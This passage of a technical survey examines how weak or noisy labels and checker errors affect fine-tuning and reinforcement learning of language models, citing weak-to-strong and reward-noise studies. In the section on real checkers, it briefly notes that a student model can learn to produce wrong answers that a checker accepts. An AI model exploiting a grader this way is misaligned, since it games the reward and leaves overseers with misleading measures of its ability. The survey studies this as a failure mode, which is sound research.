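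If the supervisor lies inside the region covered by the theorem, the bound can't show that the student outperforms it. The proof relies on an inequality that holds everywhere in that region. At the supervisor's position, the average gradient on weak labels is zero, so the inequality implies that the supervisor is at most φ/μ away from the correct direction. Its squared distance is therefore at most φ²/μ², while the stationary level of the bound is at least 2φ²/μ². The bound can establish a gain only for a supervisor outside the region, and only over the limited number of steps that the theorem covers.

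The same is true of the one-weight model. If the weak labels come from a supervisor with a single weight, the displaced centre b/h is the supervisor's weight. The student can be better than its supervisor for a while, but its weight will eventually hover around the supervisor's.

Yao and colleagues' own simulation shows a temporary gain. They used 200 input dimensions, a supervisor with a correlation of 0.5 with the correct direction, and four students that started with correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Over 2,000 steps, the student that started at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. The errors of the students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 fell quickly and levelled off before training had converged, then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error. Yao and colleagues attribute this drift to overfitting to the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

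The starting points also explain some of the students' advantage. On a sphere of radius 1, a correlation of c with the correct direction corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c) from it. That distance is 1 for the supervisor, while the two best students started at 0.77 and 0.45, so they were ahead before training on any weak labels. Another simulation gives better evidence that training itself can produce a gain. At learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, even a student that began with a larger error than the supervisor's ended with a smaller one. Much lower rates left every student where it started, and rates above about 0.01 left all of them with no useful relation to the correct direction.

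In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a similar guarantee for two-layer networks that learn a reward model. After enough steps, a fixed share of the student's relevant units point in nearly the correct direction. The guaranteed error can't fall below either the supervisor's own errors or the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks. The theorem describes the student at only one stopping time, so, like the bound by Yao and colleagues, it doesn't show whether training comes to rest or keeps oscillating.

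### The test on 471 pretraining checkpoints

Yao and colleagues also looked for a stationary level in real language models, using the students they had fine-tuned from 154 Pythia-6.9B and 317 OLMo-7B checkpoints. The students learned to pick the better of two chatbot replies, using one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Each dataset provided 4,000 examples for weak supervision and 4,000 for testing. Training lasted one epoch, which was 250 steps at a batch size of 16, and the researchers averaged the results over five seeds.

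Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to outperform the supervisor. The accuracy of students from later checkpoints fluctuates within a band, but each point on the curves is a different student trained for 250 steps, so the band doesn't show whether any of them had stopped improving.

A second measurement in the same paper suggests that the fluctuation has a cause other than the weak labels. The researchers trained linear classifiers on each checkpoint's internal activations, using the datasets' own labels instead of the supervisor's. The classifiers' accuracy also rose at first and then kept fluctuating. Over the first 50 checkpoints, it explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Since the classifiers' accuracy fluctuated without any weak labels, much of the fluctuation in the students' accuracy may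 come from differences between the pretrained checkpoints.

The experiment supports the claim that pretraining matters, since the same weak labels produced good students from late checkpoints and poor ones from early checkpoints. Testing for a stationary level would require following individual students for much longer. It would also require ceiling models, trained on correct labels with the same learning rate and batch size, to measure how much of the fluctuation remains without label errors.

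### Steady accuracy with moving weights

In the one-weight model, w changes at every step, but the distribution of its values no longer changes. Mathematicians call such a distribution *invariant*. If the process is also *ergodic*, the average over one long run equals the average over the distribution, whatever the starting point. The average accuracy can then be stable even though no individual weight settles.

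In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues trained four copies of the image classifier VGG16 from different starting points with a constant learning rate of 0.01. The weights of the four copies moved through different regions and did not converge, but their test accuracies settled into the same range, and so did the running averages. One likely reason is that many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer together with their connections changes the weights but not the network's outputs. The researchers assume that the average loss doesn't depend on the starting point. Their experiment supports this, but they don't prove it for neural networks in general.

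The movement can also include slow cycles as well as random jitter around one spot. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, found that gradient noise in several image networks was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. Such uneven noise can add a steady circulation to the random movement, and their theory predicts that the most likely paths are closed loops. They trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 epochs and discarded the first 1,000. The weights showed slow periodic movements and remained correlated over very long intervals. If accuracy follows such a cycle, part of it can look like a lasting improvement or decline.

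In the one-weight model, the learning rate changes how widely the weight fluctuates but not the value it fluctuates around. In their theory, this no longer holds when the noise is uneven. The places where the weights spend most of their time then differ from the minima of the loss, and the gap grows in proportion to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Changing the learning rate can therefore change the average level as well as the size of the fluctuations.

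A network can also have several separate low-loss regions. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, show that the learning rate acts like a temperature in this case. Each region has an energy that depends on the loss and the noise, and the share of time that training spends in a region falls exponentially with its energy divided by the learning rate. If two regions differ in energy by 0.1, training spends about 2.7 times as long in the lower-energy one at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 22,000 times as long at 0.01. The region with the lowest energy isn't necessarily the one with the lowest loss. These are long-run shares, but a fine-tuning run of a few thousand steps may never leave the region it first enters.

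Training can oscillate even without random noise. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, trained small networks on 5,000 images, using all of them at every step. At their learning rate of 2/30, the one-weight model would diverge at any curvature above 30. The networks' curvature exceeded 30, but their loss oscillated and still declined in the long run. They avoided diverging because a network's loss surface can flatten out further from the minimum, which keeps a weight from overshooting by more each time. Fluctuating accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that labels are wrong, since it can also occur with correct labels and full batches.

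### Flipped once, or at every step

Researchers use "label noise" both for errors that stay the same throughout training and for labels that the training program flips afresh at every step. These have different effects even at the same error rate. Suppose the random error in each label adds a pull with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a dataset has 2,500 labels with fixed errors, the average pull will typically be about 1/√2,500, or 0.02, in either direction. This average is the same in every epoch, so it acts like a small b and displaces the centre. If the program draws new errors at every step, they add to σ² but don't displace the centre, because their average tends to 0 over time.

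Label errors that stay the same throughout training can also stop moving the student's weights. Once the student has memorised its labels, including the wrong ones, its loss on every example is close to zero, so its gradients shrink and it can come nearly to rest. If the labels keep changing, the student can't memorise them, so the gradient noise never disappears.

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing labels can even help. In the paper's model, each input contains a weak useful signal and a large amount of irrelevant noise, and all the original labels are correct. Ordinary training brings the training loss close to zero by memorising the noise, but the student is still wrong on at least 24% of new inputs. Flipping a small share of the labels at random at each step keeps the training loss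 high, but the student learns the signal and its error on new inputs becomes very small. In an experiment with VGG16 on photographs, the advantage of random flipping increased as the researchers added more noise to the images.

Weak labels are usually fixed, because the supervisor labels the dataset once and the student sees the same labels in every epoch. Sampling new answers from the supervisor each time would turn the random part of its errors into changing noise, but its consistent mistakes would recur in every sample and still displace the student.

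### Lowering the learning rate

Most training runs reduce the learning rate towards the end. In the one-weight model, this makes the curve steadier and improves its average level, until only the displacement is left. But the effect on accuracy can differ from the effect on loss. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) compared a constant learning rate with one that fell along a cosine curve, for a language model trained on 10 billion tokens. The falling rate produced a lower loss (3.218 against 3.308) but slightly worse benchmark scores.

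A lower learning rate also slows learning. In a part of the task with a low curvature of 0.01, a student trained at a constant rate of 0.1 covers 63% of the distance to its final value in 1,000 steps. If the rate instead falls linearly from 0.1 to 0 over those steps, the student covers only 39%. If this slow part consists of the supervisor's mistakes, the falling rate protects the student much as early stopping does, but if it contains something useful, the student learns less of it.

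### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints into a single model also reduces the fluctuation. Averaging their scores instead smooths the curve but leaves each model unchanged. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, checkpoints 50 steps apart are practically independent. Averaging the weights of ten of them leaves the centre at 0.2 but reduces the standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.07, the same as for a single checkpoint at a learning rate of 0.01.

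*Through the River* (2025) illustrates the same idea with a river valley. Training moves slowly along the river while bouncing between the valley's slopes, and averaging cancels the bouncing. If averaging works like a lower learning rate, it should help most when the rate is high and add little once the rate has fallen.

The experiments mostly agree with this prediction. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification, with a learning rate that fell during training. Averaged models reached a target score in 78% of the usual number of steps. By the end of training, the advantage had almost disappeared. When predicting ad clicks, for example, averaging reduced the loss only from 0.1237 to 0.1235. During a long run, the averaged models closely matched models from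 runs whose learning rate fell faster. Averaging the checkpoints from about the last 1% of training generally worked well.

Averaging helps more when the learning rate never falls. *SwaFlow* (2026) kept the rate constant while training a language model with 3 billion parameters. Averaging the model's saved states improved performance as well as steadying it, reducing the loss on held-out text from 1.006 to 0.968 and raising accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The advantage persisted after the model was fine-tuned to follow instructions.

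Studies disagree on whether averaging can replace a falling learning rate. Ajroldi and colleagues concluded that none of the averaging variants they tried could fully do so. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports that a constant rate with averaging substantially outperformed cosine decay in long training runs of language models with 150 and 300 million parameters. The studies differ in their tasks, training lengths and tuning, any of which could explain the disagreement.

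Averaging also has a drawback, because older checkpoints lag behind if the student is still improving. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, measured this trade-off by mixing the final model with an average of recent checkpoints. In five runs of a small language model, giving the average 40% of the weight reduced the prediction error by 0.0008 bits per byte of text, while using the average alone increased it by 0.0007.

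They also found that ending the learning rate at 15% of its peak instead of 5% made the final model worse by 0.0038 bits per byte but improved the mixed model. A higher rate allows more progress late in training but causes more fluctuation, part of which averaging removes. All of these differences are small, though their direction was consistent across the runs.

None of these experiments used weak labels. For a student that is drifting back towards its supervisor, the average's lag could help, since the average would include earlier, more accurate checkpoints. The only direct evidence is from the 2023 experiments, where preliminary trials of averaged weights showed no significant improvement. This fits the one-weight model if most of the students' remaining error came from displacement, but a preliminary result can't rule out a small gain.

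A developer with some correct labels can estimate how much of the error at a plateau comes from fluctuation by comparing runs at different learning rates. In the one-weight example, the average extra loss is 0.046 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.023 at 0.01. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.020 at a rate of zero, which is the loss due to the displacement. For a real student the estimate would be rougher, because the learning rate can also shift the average level. Each run must also be long enough to settle, and a run at a tenth of the learning rate needs about ten times as many steps.

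## Do noisy rewards lower final accuracy in reinforcement learning, or only slow it?

If a training run ends before the student's accuracy levels off, it can't show whether noisy feedback lowered the final accuracy or only delayed it. This problem is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning. Theory predicts that a checker's random errors only slow the student down, but most experiments compare noisy and clean rewards after a fixed number of steps, when a delay and a lower plateau look the same. The experiments also differ in whether the checker errs independently each time it grades a question or repeats the same mistake.

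### From checker errors to training signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student writes several answers to each question, and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The checker may compare the answer with an answer key or run a program on a set of tests. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others for the same question:

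advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Each training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that question.

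A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Youden's index J is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. It equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so J is 0.6 if both rates are 0.2.

### An equation for wrong answers

*Rate or Fate?* models a student's attempts at a single question. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on p. If the steps are small and the groups large, p changes at the rate

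dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)² / σ

The factor J/σ is the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers, because GRPO divides the difference in reward by the standard deviation. The student learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, which contributes a factor of p(1 − p). This factor is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A second p(1 − p) comes from converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability.

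Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, the student drifts without improving, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. Nothing in the equation stops p partway, so the paper claims that noise changes how fast the student learns but not where it ends up. The one exception is a student that never answers correctly, because it has no right answers to reinforce.

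The paper also extends the equation to questions with several right and several wrong ways to answer. The direction still depends only on J. But the probability of right answers gradually concentrates on the right method that was most common at the start, so the student's answers become less varied as they become more accurate.

### Why slow progress can look like a floor

According to the paper, a student needs roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. That is correct when p is near one half and the two error rates are equal, but the delay grows as wrong answers become rare. With clean rewards, σ shrinks as p falls, and dividing by σ amplifies the signal from the few remaining wrong answers. A checker that sometimes rejects right answers keeps σ high, so the amplification disappears. With both error rates at 0.2, the student learns at 60% of the clean speed when p is 50%, and at 15% when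 p is 1%.

Late in training, the probability of a wrong answer is approximately

4 / (ηt)² with clean rewards

√(f(1 − f)) / (Jηt) if the checker has a false-negative rate of f

where t is the training time. With only false positives, the first formula still applies, divided by J. The table compares four checkers at ηt = 100.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Probability of a wrong answer |
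|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0004 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.0007 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.0067 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.0082 |

With both error rates at 20%, the student is wrong about 17 times as often as with clean rewards, and it would have to train until ηt ≈ 1,700 to catch up. Its accuracy curve would already look flat, however, because doubling the training time from 100 to 200 would raise accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.7%, a gain that most tests are too small to detect.

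Hard questions can create the same impression at a much lower accuracy. Suppose the student initially answers a question correctly 1% of the time. By the same equation, clean rewards raise its accuracy to 50% at ηt ≈ 20, but with the checker that has 20% error rates, it reaches 50% only at ηt ≈ 75. If a run stops between those times, the student will still fail many questions that it could have learned.

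### The code-generation test

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and groups of eight answers, and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two epochs, and they repeated each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

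| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results support the predicted change of direction at J = 0. They don't test the prediction about final accuracy, because even the student trained with clean rewards still failed 79% of the problems when training ended. At J = 0.7 the student gained about 73% as much accuracy as the student with clean rewards, which could reflect slower progress towards the same final accuracy or normal progress towards a lower one. The researchers take no position on where the curves would end.

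At J = 0.3, the student did better with false negatives than with false positives. The paper links this to the late-training formulas, but those formulas predict the opposite. The full equation explains the result better. When only 12.8% of answers are right, a checker with many false negatives accepts very few answers, so σ is 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the checker with many false positives, and the predicted starting speed is about 2.3 times as high with the first checker. On this account, false positives do more harm than false negatives while most answers are wrong, and the reverse is true once most are right.

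The equation fits some of the other figures less well. It predicts nearly equal starting speeds for J = 0.7 and for J = 0.3 with only false negatives, but the gains were 5.8 and 3.2 points. One likely reason is that the equation assumes large groups. The checker with 70% false negatives accepts about 4% of answers at the start, so it would accept none in nearly three-quarters of groups of eight, and the student would learn nothing from those groups.

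The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than predicted. The equation gives a starting speed about a fifteenth as fast as the clean one, but accuracy fell to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the student's answers may have grown longer as they got worse. The training program cut off answers that exceeded the length limit and gave them no reward, which would have reduced J further.

### Runs with time to catch up

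A delay caused by noisy rewards affects the final comparison less if training continues until the clean run has stopped improving. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems. With clean rewards, its average score on the tests rose from 0.487 to about 0.89. The clean runs reached their best scores around step 209 on average, before the final comparison at step 259.

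In the main experiment, each group of answers had a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed. Scores averaged over two late checkpoints were within 1 point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, 2.0 points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate loss at that rate.

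Reversing all the rewards in a group does relatively little damage, because it reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If 20% of groups are reversed, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, the same factor as J. Flipping the rewards of single answers also creates false differences between equally good answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right and the checker rejects one by mistake. The student would learn nothing from this group with clean rewards, but now the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Reversing the whole group would have left all eight rewards equal.

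The experiments are consistent with this explanation. With clean rewards, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900. At a noise rate of 10%, its best score was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed all the results for single answers, and 0.854 when they reversed single test results. The average reward for an answer of a given quality was the same in all three noisy conditions, so the average error rate doesn't determine the effect on training. Each of the lower figures comes from only two runs.

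*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports similar tolerance in mathematics. It cites *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts for J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

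### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training runs include a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model, with distance usually measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty pulls the student back towards its original answers, so p settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. Noise weakens only the push, so p settles closer to its starting value. In these runs, noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training.

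El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the final accuracy with noisy rewards is then strictly lower than with clean ones, however long training continues. As long as J is above zero, it remains higher than the starting accuracy. In their idealised version of GRPO, each round of training changes the student's accuracy to

1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a) · e^(−J/(βσ)))

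where a is the accuracy of the starting model and σ depends on the student's accuracy in the previous round.

Suppose a is 20% and both error rates are 0.2. With β = 0.5, repeating this calculation gives an accuracy of about 76%, compared with almost 100% under clean rewards. With β = 0.1, accuracy ends above 99.99% under both noisy and clean rewards. The theorem guarantees a gap, but the gap can be far too small to matter when the penalty is weak.

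Gupta and Joshi report that random reward flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. Noise alone may not explain the largest losses, because training lasted a fixed number of epochs and the algorithm omitted clipping, a standard limit on how much a single update can change the student. In a short additional test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

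### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong entry in an answer key produces the same error every time the student sees the question. The equation for p applies to each question separately, with that question's J. If the key is wrong for a question, the checker rejects every right answer, so the true-positive rate is zero and J can't be positive.

Suppose 30% of the entries in an answer key are wrong, and half of the student's wrong answers to those questions match the wrong entries. J is −0.5 for those questions and 1 for the rest. The average is positive, at 0.55, but a student that learned each question separately would end up wrong on 30% of the questions. Its accuracy on new questions depends on how well it can generalise from the questions with correct entries.

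Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much wrong labels lower accuracy. In 2025, Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. The labels in that earlier study were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic check had marked as wrong. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that eight were correct. In some cases the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the check had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

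Using GPT-5 models and manual checks, the researchers found that about 2,500 of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. They removed those problems, 16.4% of the dataset, and kept 12,769. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels, it finished 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points below it on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the required format.

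The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang stopped training after three epochs because they saw no further improvement. This makes it less likely that the wrong labels only slowed training, although they could have missed a very slow rise in accuracy.

The wrong labels were especially easy for the student to learn because they were mistakes the same model had already made. The average training reward was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones. Training on them also reduced the range of problems the student could solve. With several attempts per problem, the trained student solved up to 6.1% fewer than the untrained model.

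Real annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang studied Text2SQL, in which a model translates a question into a database query. They found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate.

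They also tested several modified algorithms on maths problems with half of the labels wrong. None consistently recovered the lost accuracy, not even one that corrects for noise and was given the true noise rate. Such corrections rescale the rewards as if the checker had the same error rates on every question, and they can't identify which labels are wrong.

### Wrong labels that the student can and can't produce

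The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the student ever gives that answer. If it never does, the checker rejects all its answers, J is zero for that question, and the student learns nothing from it. If it does, training reinforces the mistake. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. In one version, they replaced correct labels with text the model was unlikely to write, and in the other, with wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average accuracy on six maths tests, which was 24.8% before training.

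| Share of wrong labels | Labels the student can't produce | Labels the student produces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Wrong labels that the student can't produce mostly waste training data. With 90% of the labels wrong, only 80 of the 800 problems had correct ones, but the student still gained more than 11 points in accuracy. It finished below its starting accuracy when the same share of wrong labels came from its own mistakes.

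When half of the labels were wrong, the student at first improved about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled training problems. Later it continued to improve on the correctly labelled ones but fell behind on the others. Yang and colleagues explain the early phase by shared weights, because learning to solve one problem often helps with another. Under their assumptions, the right answer gains ground even on wrongly labelled problems if the share of wrong labels is below

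γC / (γC + W)

where C and W are the average strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much learning one problem helps with another. If C and W are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

They used the early phase to repair labels during training. Their method replaces a label with the student's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has remained the most common one over time. When half of the labels came from the student's own mistakes, this raised test accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. The student's most common answer had levelled off at around 60% accuracy on the training problems, but rose above 80% once the repairs began. The wrong labels had therefore made the student level off below the accuracy it could reach.

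### Reward saturation and model family

The same share of wrong labels can affect some models much more than others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested seven pairings of a Qwen or Llama model with maths, science or graph puzzles. They replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most pairings, accuracy with up to 30% wrong labels stayed close to accuracy with correct labels. Qwen models still benefited from training in maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles deteriorated when 50% or more of the labels were wrong.

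The combinations whose training reward levelled off sooner under clean labels generally tolerated less noise. Rahman and colleagues define the *saturation step* as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. They measured it in runs with only eight training examples, all correctly labelled. The table shows how much each model had improved on one related test by that step.

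| Subject and test | Model | Saturation step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Maths, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Maths, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 1.8 |
| Graphs, Largest Island | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 |
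| Graphs, Largest Island | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 1.8 |

Late saturation usually went with a large gain. Rahman and colleagues propose that this is because a model that saturates quickly has memorised the training answers, while a slower one is still learning methods that work on new problems. In maths, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise level, so it learned wrong labels about as easily as correct ones. Its written reasoning also supported its final answers less often than Qwen's did.

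The relationship has exceptions. On another graph puzzle, Llama gained 10.1 points and Qwen 8.3, although Llama saturated much sooner. All the fast-saturating models in the table are Llama models, so some other difference between the two families could explain much of the pattern. Developers also can't be certain of the saturation step during a run, because the reward may still reach a new maximum.

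An experiment with a single Llama model gives better evidence that earlier training matters. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The resulting model saturated later and improved even with 70% wrong labels. Without the mathematical text, the worked solutions brought no meaningful improvement at that noise level. The developer's standard version, already trained to follow instructions, didn't improve either.

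### Why the results for wrong labels differ

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the apparent contradictions by separating random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. This explains why Plesner and colleagues found small losses while Zhu and Kang found larger ones. But it doesn't explain why Rahman and colleagues found so little harm at 30% noise, since they also used the model's own wrong answers.

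That disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise would look small on most accuracy curves, and a model can benefit from training at 70% noise and still finish well below the clean result. Rahman and colleagues also selected problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could already produce a right answer to each one. If some of their supposedly wrong labels were correct, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang examined, the true noise rate was lower than stated. Even a few correct labels could matter, because training on just eight examples improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by almost 30 points.

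Results also vary by model family. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

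Researchers disagree about why models can improve when trained on noisy rewards. Clipping may reinforce a style of reasoning that the model already favours, or the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third proposal is that strong models of any family can improve this way. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so reports of noise tolerance may not carry over to other families.

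### Errors of real checkers

Real checkers' errors are rarely as uniform as random flips. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The two checkers' J values are about 0.90 and 0.50, so if their errors were random, they would slow the student's learning but not lower its final accuracy.

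In practice, students haven't always improved when J was positive. In one study from the review, the student got worse when the checker's accuracy was 81% or less and improved when it was 92% or more. If right and wrong answers are equally common, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. In theory, the student should make clear progress at that level, so the errors were probably not random. A student can also learn to produce the wrong answers that a checker accepts, which can stop or reverse its progress even if such errors are rare at first.

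False negatives have a milder effect, but they can still leave the student less accurate at the end of a run. In another study from the review, a rule-based checker's natural false negatives slowed early learning, and the student finished at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when those errors were repaired. Longer training could shrink the 2.6-point difference, but we can't tell from results at a fixed budget.

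J may also change as the student improves. The review cites a checker without an answer key that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both groups, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. Reinforcement learning with such a checker could nearly stop well before the student reached full accuracy. That comparison was between different models, but Gupta and Joshi also report a decline within a single training run that used the student's own most common answer as the label. Reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. For checkers that rely on a trusted answer key or set of tests, they describe such a decline as a hypothesis.

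## How much does accuracy vary between runs that differ only in their seed?

Retraining a student with a new seed often changes its score by less than a point, but the scores of some fine-tuned language models change by several points, and a few runs fail completely. Many of the gaps between training on clean labels and training on noisy ones are no bigger than these changes. To judge whether luck could explain such a gap, a researcher has to know how much of a score's variation comes from training and how much from the test.

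### What a seed controls

A seed can determine the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the student samples, and so which ones earn a reward.

Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which the initial weights had more effect than the order of the examples and another that found the opposite. It also cites evidence that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a very different network. If so, any small change is enough to alter the result, and it hardly matters which change the seed makes.

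The seed controls different things in different papers. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it set the initial weights and dropout, but every run saw the training examples in the same order, so the reported spread probably understates the full variation. In the label-noise experiments of *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026), the seed also redrew the label errors, so the reported spread includes variation from both training and which labels were wrong.

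Weak-to-strong experiments have a similar extra source of variation, because the supervisor also comes from a training run. Ten students trained on one supervisor's labels all share its accidental mistakes, so the spread between them doesn't include the variation from retraining the supervisor. Suppose students' accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points from retraining the supervisor and 1 point from retraining a student on the same labels. The average of ten students from one supervisor then has a standard error of √(2² + 1²/10), or 2.0 points. With five supervisors and two students each, the standard error falls to √(2²/5 + 1²/10), or 0.95 points.

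### The luck of the test

Even a model that never changes gets a different score on a different set of test items. If its accuracy is p and the test has n independently chosen items, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

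This *sampling error* has two parts when a model samples its answers at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise*, which comes from differences between a model's answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly every time and has a 60% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, and the variance per question is 0.16, of which 0.04 is data noise and 0.12 is prediction noise. Repeated evaluations on the same 1,000 questions would vary with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Averaging 16 answers per question would reduce that to 0.3 points, but the 0.6 points from the choice of questions would remain.

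Repeating an evaluation on the same items can't measure data noise, the error that comes from the choice of items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, includes three runs of one model with different seeds. The model always chose its most likely output, and its scores varied by less than half a point. The paper warns against using that figure to compare models, because it leaves out data noise, which is the larger source of error.

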